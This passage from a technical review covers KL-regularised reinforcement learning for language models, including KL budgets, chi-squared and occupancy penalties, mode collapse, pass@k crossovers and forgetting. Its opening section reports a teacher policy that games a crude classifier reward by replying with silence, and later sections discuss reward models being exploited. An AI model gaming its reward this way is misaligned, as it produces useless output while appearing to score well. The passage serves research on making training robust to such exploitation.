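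They enforced the budget through the network's design because they could not find a fixed β that worked. Once the policy discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed a small penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the policy from learning anything.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty turns take few tokens, so many more of them fitted into the conversation. The teacher used most of its KL budget in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a transcript contains several silent exchanges. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour but sustained it less reliably.

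GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts. The figures show how often it chose the first-named teacher.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A policy within 10 nats of the reference model can always do something that the reference model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding to a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy was further from real conversations than from the reference model that imitated them.

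Lengthening the conversation while keeping the total KL budget fixed lowered the average divergence per token, but empty replies remained about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20.

The experiment supports part of the theorem's reasoning. It shows that a policy can switch an imitative model into a simple, unwanted pattern with little further increase in KL divergence, but it does not show that high-reward behaviour is generally simple enough to exploit in this way. The researchers deliberately used a crude reward, and their evidence comes from three runs at 20 nats and three at 10. They discarded a fourth 10-nat run because it had learned too little.

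As a remedy, they propose using a more cautious imitator as the reference model. It keeps every explanation of the trusted people's behavior that remains plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible explanations give an action 2%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and any policy with a finite divergence from the imitator must avoid it. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system stops and asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy's divergence from the cautious imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the trusted people, so limiting the first also limits the second.

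In 2024, Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build this imitator. They suggested that a group of models might approximate it, but hesitated to recommend this where a catastrophe was possible, because the group might miss an important explanation. Frequent requests for help could also make the system less useful, although in theory they become rarer over time.

### Penalising where the policy ends up

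Small changes to individual actions can add up when each action affects what happens next. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated diabetes patient. The reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less insulin at each step. Its choices stay close to those of the original policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

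They propose penalising the difference between the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state, or takes each action in each state. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. This is the average ratio of an outcome's new probability to its old one, minus one, whereas the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. If a policy raises an outcome's probability from 1 in 22,000 to 1, the KL divergence is 10 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 22,000.

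This choice gives a guarantee. Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of c under the original policy. With both gains in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) × [ gain in proxy − √((1 − c²) × chi-squared divergence) ].

If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, a rise of 0.9 standard deviations in the proxy guarantees a rise of at least 0.375 standard deviations in the true reward. If the proxy rises by only 0.5, the bound is negative and the true reward may have fallen. Applying the bound requires knowing the correlation, so the true reward must be measured on at least a sample of the original policy's behaviour.

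The chi-squared divergence also strongly penalizes the heavy-tailed exploit that the KL divergence barely penalizes. In the second row of the threshold table above, the KL divergence is 0.00047 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 250 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in several simulated environments, where they could compute the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher rewards are better, so numbers closer to zero are improvements.

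| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −48.9 | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 | −1.15 |

In the glucose task, the penalty on actions prevented a disaster but did not improve on the original policy, while a penalty on the states and actions visited produced a large gain. Estimating this second penalty requires an extra network that learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the original's, which complicates training.

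The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives a single response, because the whole response counts as one action and nothing follows it. Laidlaw and colleagues could therefore compare only the two divergences, KL and chi-squared, in this setting. They used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The original policy scored 16.37, while the trained policies scored 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. The difference between the last two is small given how much the KL runs varied. The case for penalising visited states is stronger for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, because early actions change the model's later inputs, but these experiments did not include such a model.

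### A limit on damage

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as "a last-resort hedge", because training still maximises the same faulty reward, only over a smaller range of policies. The paper's preferred approach is to correct the reward first. The experiments mostly support this description, but the penalty can still help a great deal. Ackermann and colleagues' larger policy scored 55.5% with a KL penalty and 1.9% without one, and training without a penalty was disastrous in all of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments.

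It is unclear whether the penalty does more than early stopping. Gao and colleagues found no evidence that it does, while Ackermann and colleagues' instruction-following runs suggest that it can. The two teams used different algorithms and reward models, and Gao and colleagues had warned that other settings might change their result. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare runs with and without the penalty, stopping each where it scores best on a quality measure not used in training.

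The theorems limit what such a comparison could establish, because a β that works for one reward model may not work for another. The outcome depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed and whether they vary with response quality. Both can change during training, as the policy moves towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. Developers can have people compare responses from the current policy and retrain the reward model on the results, which corrects errors where the policy is most likely to exploit them. This costs more than adjusting β, and it still misses any property that those people don't notice.

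## Why does the range of answers shrink despite the penalty?

Reinforcement learning often leaves a model giving much the same answer every time, even with a KL penalty. Researchers usually cite Kirk and colleagues' 2023 work on learning from human feedback as early evidence that training improves quality but reduces diversity. Many later papers blamed poor exploration or badly chosen settings. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the objective itself is often the cause, because its optimum can be so concentrated that even perfect training would make diversity collapse.

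### A target that is already narrow

The argument starts from the optimal-policy formula. For any two answers, the target's odds equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/β).

If the reference model gives two answers equally often, the reward difference alone determines which one the fine-tuned model favors. GX-Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other.

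If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the target keeps the reference model's odds between them at every β. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, which the reference model gives 20% and 0.2% of the time, and a checker gives each a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the target gives the common answer 99% of the time and the rarer one 1%. Lowering β further removes the remaining wrong answers, but the odds between the two correct ones stay at 100 to 1.

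When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer ends up more likely. The table shows the same pair of answers when the rarer one scores 0.1 higher.

| β | Odds in the target |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 to 1 for the common answer |
| 0.05 | 14 to 1 for the common answer |
| 0.022 | About even |
| 0.01 | 220 to 1 for the rarer answer |
| 0.001 | 10^41 to 1 for the rarer answer |

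Both answers stay common only in a narrow band of β values, and the band differs for each pair. In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues used the formula to predict that the preferred answer would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

Whether the equal-reward case counts as a collapse depends on the goal. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, and odds of 100 to 1 fail that test. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a much weaker test, which is that every answer keeps a nonzero probability. It proves this from the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. A third aim is to keep the reference model's odds, and the target does that exactly for answers of equal reward. Those odds can be worth keeping, for example when they reflect how plausible each of several hypotheses is,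 but they are a poor guide when someone wants ten different story ideas. In the example, the rarer correct answer became five times as common, so training narrowed the range only in the sense that wrong answers disappeared.

Labellers' tastes could narrow the target further. Suppose they slightly prefer familiar text, so that the learned reward rises by 0.05 (an invented figure) for each nat of log-probability under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the target then raises the reference model's odds between two answers to the power 1.5, so 100 to 1 becomes 1,000 to 1. At β = 0.05, the power is 2 and the odds become 10,000 to 1. Measuring the real preference would require comparisons between answers of equal quality, because familiar wording may also be clearer. A reward model built from a pretrained network could also inherit a bias toward familiar text from that network, as happened with the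 value biases that Christian and colleagues found.

### Why forward KL is not an automatic cure

Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". This description fits when the distribution being trained is too simple to match its target. For example, when a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads it over both. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so in principle minimizing either divergence can bring it close to such a target.

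Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one also changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes

target(y) = β × ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their odds again stay where the reference model put them. In the example with two correct answers, the target at β = 0.1 gives them 91% and 0.9%, and the remaining 8% goes to wrong answers.

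When rewards differ, forward KL favors the higher-reward answer less strongly than reverse KL does. If two answers start out equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β is 0.001, the odds in favor of the better answer are 200 to 1 under forward KL and 10^43 to 1 under reverse KL. Even with forward KL, the weaker answer appears only 0.5% of the time.

The mass-covering intuition applies more directly to methods that first define a target distribution and then minimise the forward KL from that target to the policy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* does this with a target built from the rewards of a group of sampled answers. Adding a forward KL penalty to an ordinary reward objective is a different procedure, although both are called "forward KL".

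### How equal answers drift apart

Without a penalty, nothing in the objective determines the balance between equally good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens when a policy simply follows the gradient of expected reward. They treat each possible answer as a single choice with its own adjustable score, and turn the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. For answers i and j,

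rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j,

where a is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If two answers have the same reward, they share one advantage a, and the right-hand side becomes a × (p_i − p_j). The more common answer therefore pulls ahead because it is more common.

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 20% of the time, a second correct answer 10%, and a single wrong answer 70%. Running the equation forward from these probabilities gives these results.

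| Accuracy | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Odds between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 20% | 10% | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| 99% | 92% | 7% | 14 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2% | 43 to 1 |

The drift slows as accuracy approaches 100%, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero. Each row takes several times as much training as the one before. A run that stops at 90% accuracy would lose far less diversity than one that continues for the last few per cent.

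Sinha and colleagues go too far in claiming that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm or regularisation. With a KL penalty, the exact optimum keeps equally rewarded answers at their reference odds, so the penalty counteracts the drift. The update rule also matters. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses natural policy gradient, which measures each step by the change in probabilities instead of the change in scores. Under that rule, strategies with the same average success keep their relative odds throughout training.

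### Paying more for rarer answers

Sinha and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer's reward by how often that answer appears. In a group of 16 samples, suppose eight give one correct answer and two give another. The first appears half the time, so each copy gets a reward of 1/0.5 = 2. The second appears an eighth of the time, so each copy gets 1/0.125 = 8. Both answers now get 16 in total, so the more common one no longer has an advantage. In theory, the policy converges to giving each answer a probability proportional to its reward.

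The experiment used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions, and measured what share of those solutions the trained model produced. Both methods used GRPO and a KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D reconstruction | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean rules | 10% | 61% |

The gains are large but depend on the settings. On the causal task, groups of four gave 18%, hardly better than ordinary GRPO. The 44% came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and scaling cap. The method also has to recognise when two responses give the same answer, which is easy for graphs but hard for essays. It preserves only the kind of variety it measures. In a grid experiment with two equally good destinations, the corrected policy kept visiting both but used only a few of the possible routes to each.

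GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward in another way, which they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers above it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(anchor) + β × log( ref(anchor) / ref(y) ),

and answers below the threshold keep their original reward. With the correct answers at 20% and 0.2% and β = 0.1, the rarer one receives 1 + 0.1 × ln 100 = 1.46. The extra 0.46 multiplies its odds by exactly 100, so the target gives both answers equally often.

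In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter model had to produce a 1 or a 2 and earned the same reward for either. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one run settled on a single number, usually the one the starting model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. Results for creative questions were more mixed. The table compares a 1.7-billion-parameter model before and after training, using a reward model that was not used in training to score quality.

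| Training | Quality | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved the quality of answers and made their wording more varied, but their variety of meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the answers, stayed below its starting level. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose by only a little more than the measurement error. In drug design, MARA found about 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than a standard method, though in one test its molecules fell into fewer structural groups.

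One reason for the gap between wording and meaning may be that MARA's target gives equal probability to each response above the reward threshold, so an idea with a thousand phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one. MARA also weakens the KL penalty's protection against reward errors. The bonus for a good answer exactly offsets the penalty for being improbable under the reference model, so a bizarre response that the reward model wrongly places above the threshold becomes as likely in the target as a sound one. MARA is therefore safer with a reliable checker than with a learned reward model.

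### Rehearsing the earlier model's answers

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward and changes the divergence. Before training, the researchers sample eight answers to each prompt to identify the prompts that the model already solves reliably. They apply only a divergence penalty to those prompts and only a reward to the rest. They try two divergences for the penalty: forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

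Li and colleagues compute the forward KL penalty on stored correct answers from the reference model. The penalty therefore amounts to training the model to keep imitating its own earlier correct answers, including solutions that the current policy no longer produces and that would never appear in the samples used for a reverse KL penalty.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to write database queries and tested on Bird, which matches the training data, and on Spider, which covers other databases. Pass@16 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

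| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% |

On Bird, forward KL preserved no more of the model's range of answers than reverse KL did, and every trained model solved fewer problems in 16 attempts (pass@16) than the model it started from. But when Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the Jensen-Shannon penalty to every prompt, Bird pass@16 rose to 76.6%, slightly above the starting model, while accuracy on a single attempt fell to 57.4%. Forward KL did preserve more than reverse KL on Spider. In mathematics, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon raised a Qwen model's average score over several attempts to between 70% and 71%, compared with 68% for reverse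 KL.

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to doubt this, since a forward KL penalty wouldn't make equally rewarded answers equally likely at the optimum either. The new method also applies a penalty on different prompts than the baselines do and, unlike them, replays stored correct answers, so either difference could account for some of the gain.

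### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

Pass@k extends the measure above to k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds.

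*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) finds that the published evidence for these crossovers was weaker than it looked, though many readers took them as proof that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Of nine public models tested at the usual limits on response length, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that one didn't survive a correction for testing several models. Some of these tests had little chance of detecting a small loss, so they don't rule one out.

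The length limit matters because base models tend to write longer answers, and a cut-off answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31% of its answers and its trained version in 12%, and no crossover appeared. A clear crossover appeared when the limit was 32,000 tokens.

Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems at the longer limit. The figures are each trained model's lead over its starting model, in percentage points.

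| Model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The data support a crossover for the two smaller models but not for the two larger ones. Yang also trained several small models from one base model and drew up to 4,096 answers per problem. All four models trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while one trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout.

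In other experiments, reinforcement learning widened the set of solved problems. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. Given 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the trained model solved 33 that its SFT starting point never solved, and failed on only one that the starting point had solved.

### What the narrow target cannot explain

GX-Chen and colleagues explain why a model repeats one correct answer, but not why a crossover occurs. With a reward of 1 or 0, the target multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor, exp(1/β). If the model reached this target, pass@k would rise at every k on every problem it was not already certain to solve. A crossover therefore means that training missed the target. Similarly, Liu proves that if the model had a separate policy for each problem and followed the exact gradient,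 its chance of success would never fall on any problem.

Real networks share what they learn across problems. Suppose a model has two methods, one that solves only 80% of the problems and one that solves only the other 20%, and it uses each half the time. Training it to use the first method 90% of the time raises accuracy on one attempt from 50% to 74%, but lowers the share of problems solved within ten attempts from 99.9% to 93%. Liu proves that if each method is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in average accuracy lowers success on at least one problem. However, Liu assumes a fixed list of methods, so the proof doesn't cover training that teaches a new method or improves an old one. Liu's broader conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve depends on that assumption, and the *AuXSpec* result suggests that the assumption can fail.

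Sampling is a second reason the range of answers shrinks. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one 85% of the time, so training rarely reinforces the right approach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that losses are concentrated on such problems, and that holding the model close to its base version on them preserves more of the rare correct answers.

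Yang adds that performance on hard problems improves on average, and that the losses come from a small minority of problems. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Of the problems that the base models could solve, the trained models never solved 2% to 3%. On those problems, they finished their answers normally but kept reaching the same wrong result, often the base model's most common mistake.

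### Lost ability or lower frequency?

A fall in pass@k may mean that the trained model can no longer solve a problem, or only that it solves it much less often. If the chance of solving a problem drops from 1% to 0.01% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 2.5%. The model could still produce a correct answer, but few people would ever see it.

Some researchers also question whether the base model ever had the ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that large-k scores on such tests partly measure luck. It proposes counting only problems that a model answers correctly in at least a chosen share of attempts, which changes the ranking of several training methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes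 Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Under the stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead, most clearly on AIME 2025.

Lucky guesses can't explain all the losses, because guessing is very unlikely to solve a problem 14 times in 128 attempts or produce a working database query. For problems the trained models no longer solved, Yang gave them the opening of a correct solution by the base model, up to 4,096 tokens long. Most of the time, they still failed to finish it correctly. A lower chance of starting on the right approach therefore doesn't fully explain those failures, though further training might still recover the lost solutions.

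## Do skills outside the training prompts survive?

Fine-tuning can also weaken skills that the training prompts don't exercise. In recent experiments on single tasks, reinforcement learning caused far less of this forgetting than SFT, even without a KL penalty. On a series of unfamiliar tasks, however, reinforcement learning still caused heavy forgetting, and the usual KL penalty did not consistently prevent it.

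### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

In 2022, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and a French-to-English translation test, despite its KL penalty, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of performance on other tasks caused by training a model to do what people want.

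The training prompts came from OpenAI's customers. In a sample that contractors sorted by use, 45.6% asked for open-ended writing and 11.2% for brainstorming. Only 2.6% were "closed" questions, which the model must answer from a supplied text, the nearest match to SQuAD and DROP. Translation had no category, and over 96% of the data was in English.

Because the penalty is averaged over the training prompts, a shift of 2 nats on closed questions and none elsewhere would add only 0.052 nats to it. If no training prompt asked for a translation, the penalty would not measure changes in translation at all. An update that improves brainstorming can still change how the model translates, because both tasks use the same weights. The penalty also kept the policy close to the SFT model, not to GPT-3, so it would have helped to preserve any damage that SFT had already done.

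With the pretraining term that OpenAI added as a repair, the objective became:

expected reward − β × KL(policy‖SFT model) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The coefficient γ sets the weight of the new term. If an update makes some pretraining passage 100 times less likely, the term falls by 4.6γ for that passage, whether or not any customer prompt resembles it. Maximising this term alone is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence from the distribution of pretraining text to the policy. The term therefore covers a much wider range of text than the penalty, and it doesn't depend on the SFT model.

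The extra term greatly reduced the drops in score on the four benchmarks, and labellers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without it. But on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the larger models did slightly worse with the term than without it. The smallest model trained with the term was also slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Some skills survived even though very few training prompts involved them. InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting.

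### Less forgetting with no penalty at all

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares forgetting under reinforcement learning and SFT. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with β set to zero and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The SFT runs used the same prompts, with correct answers written by DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The researchers measured forgetting by testing each model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

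A higher learning rate tends to improve performance on the new task but do more damage to old skills, so comparing a single run of each method would prove little. Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

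The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best one was the forward KL divergence from the starting model to the trained policy, measured on prompts from the *new* task. (They call the starting model the base model, but it had already been through instruction tuning, so their results say nothing about what that earlier stage cost.)

Most of the evidence comes from a toy problem. Researchers first trained a small network on two tasks, one with pictures of digits and one with pictures of clothes. The digit task accepted any even digit as the label for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. This took so little compute that they could make about 500 measurements per method.

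In a three-layer image classifier, a quadratic curve in the forward KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). Reverse KL reached 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, the same kind of curve in forward KL gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. That may be right, but the classifier result doesn't show that the fit is as close for language models.

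In a more direct test on the toy problem, the researchers found the distribution of correct labels closest to the starting network's output for each picture, then used labels drawn from it for SFT. This version of SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning. SFT on two arbitrary labelings, one with every even number labeled 0 and every odd number labeled 1, gave worse trade-offs, but the results fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL divergence.

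If the starting network spreads its probability equally over the five correct labels, labeling every even number 0 adds ln 5, or 1.6 nats, more reverse KL than keeping that spread, and it makes the network no more accurate. So SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its examples are close enough to what the model already does. Nobody can construct the ideal examples this way for a real language task, because there are far too many possible responses to list.

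### Why on-policy training stays close

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in several ways, any of which could explain the difference in forgetting. It trains on the current policy's own responses, it can lower the probability of wrong answers, and it often includes a KL penalty.

On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effect of on-policy training from the effect of learning from bad answers. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad answers taken from outside sources behaved like SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the KL penalty by running GRPO with β at 0.05 and at zero. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar in every case except Llama models trained on instruction following. They also tried REINFORCE, an older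 algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparison between answers. It learned less than GRPO, but in most cases it forgot just as little.

That leaves the on-policy responses. Shenfeld and colleagues explain their effect for a reward of 1 or 0:

1. Sample answers from the policy and discard the wrong ones. The distribution of the remaining answers has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the policy of any distribution that is always correct.
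2. Update the network towards those answers.
3. Sample again from the new policy and repeat.

Under certain conditions, this procedure provably converges, without a KL penalty, to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, among those the network can represent. If the starting model is right 30% of the time, the closest always-correct policy has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, from it. SFT doesn't tend toward the closest correct policy. If it teaches the model to always give one particular answer that the model would have written once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

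The proof assumes a family of policies with a convenient geometry that real networks generally lack, as the researchers acknowledge. It also assumes that each update reaches its goal almost exactly. Ordinary gradient steps don't, which is why the probabilities of equally good answers drift apart in Sinha and colleagues' analysis. In the earlier example, two correct answers that began at 20% and 10% drifted to 98% and 2%, a divergence of about 1.5 nats from the starting policy. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the two-to-one ratio and diverges by 1.2 nats, while SFT on the second answer alone would lead to a divergence of 2.3 nats. On-policy training therefore tends towards nearby solutions but doesn't necessarily find the nearest, which may partly explain why the constructed labels did better in the toy problem.

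Chen and colleagues offer a different picture, treating a model's behaviour as a probability distribution with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. SFT trains only on examples from the new task. If the second peak is in the wrong place, SFT can quickly make those examples more likely by taking probability from the first. Reinforcement learning trains on samples from the policy itself. In the simulation, it moved the second peak towards the target and left the first almost unchanged, while SFT reduced the first peak's overlap with the target by 12%.

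The result depends on having two humps. With only one, reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old knowledge than SFT (70% against 64%), because the only way to reach the new task was to leave the old one. Even with two humps, reinforcement learning began to lose old knowledge when the new task was further away.

### Near answers, distant policies

In experiments on real models, Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion as *RL's Razor* about which method forgets less. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets. The answers used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives changes in percentage points for the larger models. A negative loss is an improvement.

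| Model and new task | SFT: gain on new task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on new task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
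| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

For these narrow tasks, the modern equivalent of the alignment tax ranged from zero to almost 40 points, and the training method mattered more than any other factor compared.

Some skills that seem lost after fine-tuning may still be recoverable. In a test of general conversation, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on the arithmetic puzzle, but was 42.0% after GRPO. A model that had started to treat every request as a puzzle would lose every comparison in this test, even if it had kept its other skills. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining brought back abilities that had seemed lost. Shenfeld and colleagues considered this possibility too, so they also compared how their models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs internally. On a scale where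 1 means no change from the starting model, a model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94. An SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56, which shows that more than its output format had changed.

The two papers disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across all their models, methods and tasks, which corresponds to a straight-line R² of 0.27. This is a much looser relationship than the R² of 0.71, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because 0.71 comes from a quadratic curve fitted to different runs. The results below are for one small Qwen model, in order of forward KL divergence on the new task. "Own answers" means SFT on the starting model's own correct answers.

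| Training | New task | KL divergence | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Knowledge | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| GRPO | Instructions | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| SFT, own answers | Knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| SFT, 70B answers | Knowledge | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| SFT, own answers | Instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| GRPO | Arithmetic | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| SFT, 70B answers | Instructions | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| SFT, 70B answers | Arithmetic | 846.6 | 29.5 |
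| SFT, own answers | Arithmetic | 896.1 | 19.5 |

A divergence of 3.0 came with a loss of 14 points, and a divergence of 34.9 came with a loss of less than one point. Part of this scatter comes from the method, since each divergence is estimated from 100 examples and the set of other tasks changes with the new task. But even within the knowledge task, the SFT run with the smaller divergence forgot more.

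The runs on the model's own answers fit the theory least well. Their training examples were sampled from the starting model and filtered for correctness, which is the first step of the procedure above, so they come from the closest distribution to the starting model that is always correct. Yet a small Llama model trained on them for the knowledge task lost 34.6 points on other tasks, and its divergence from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Two passes over a fixed set of examples probably pushed the model towards those particular sentences, well past the distribution they came from. A learning rate one-tenth as high reduced the forgetting but also left the model worse at the new task, even after more passes.

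When Chen and colleagues drew new answers from the current policy at the start of every pass, SFT matched or beat its earlier accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit from on-policy training without sampling at every step.

### When reinforcement learning forgets

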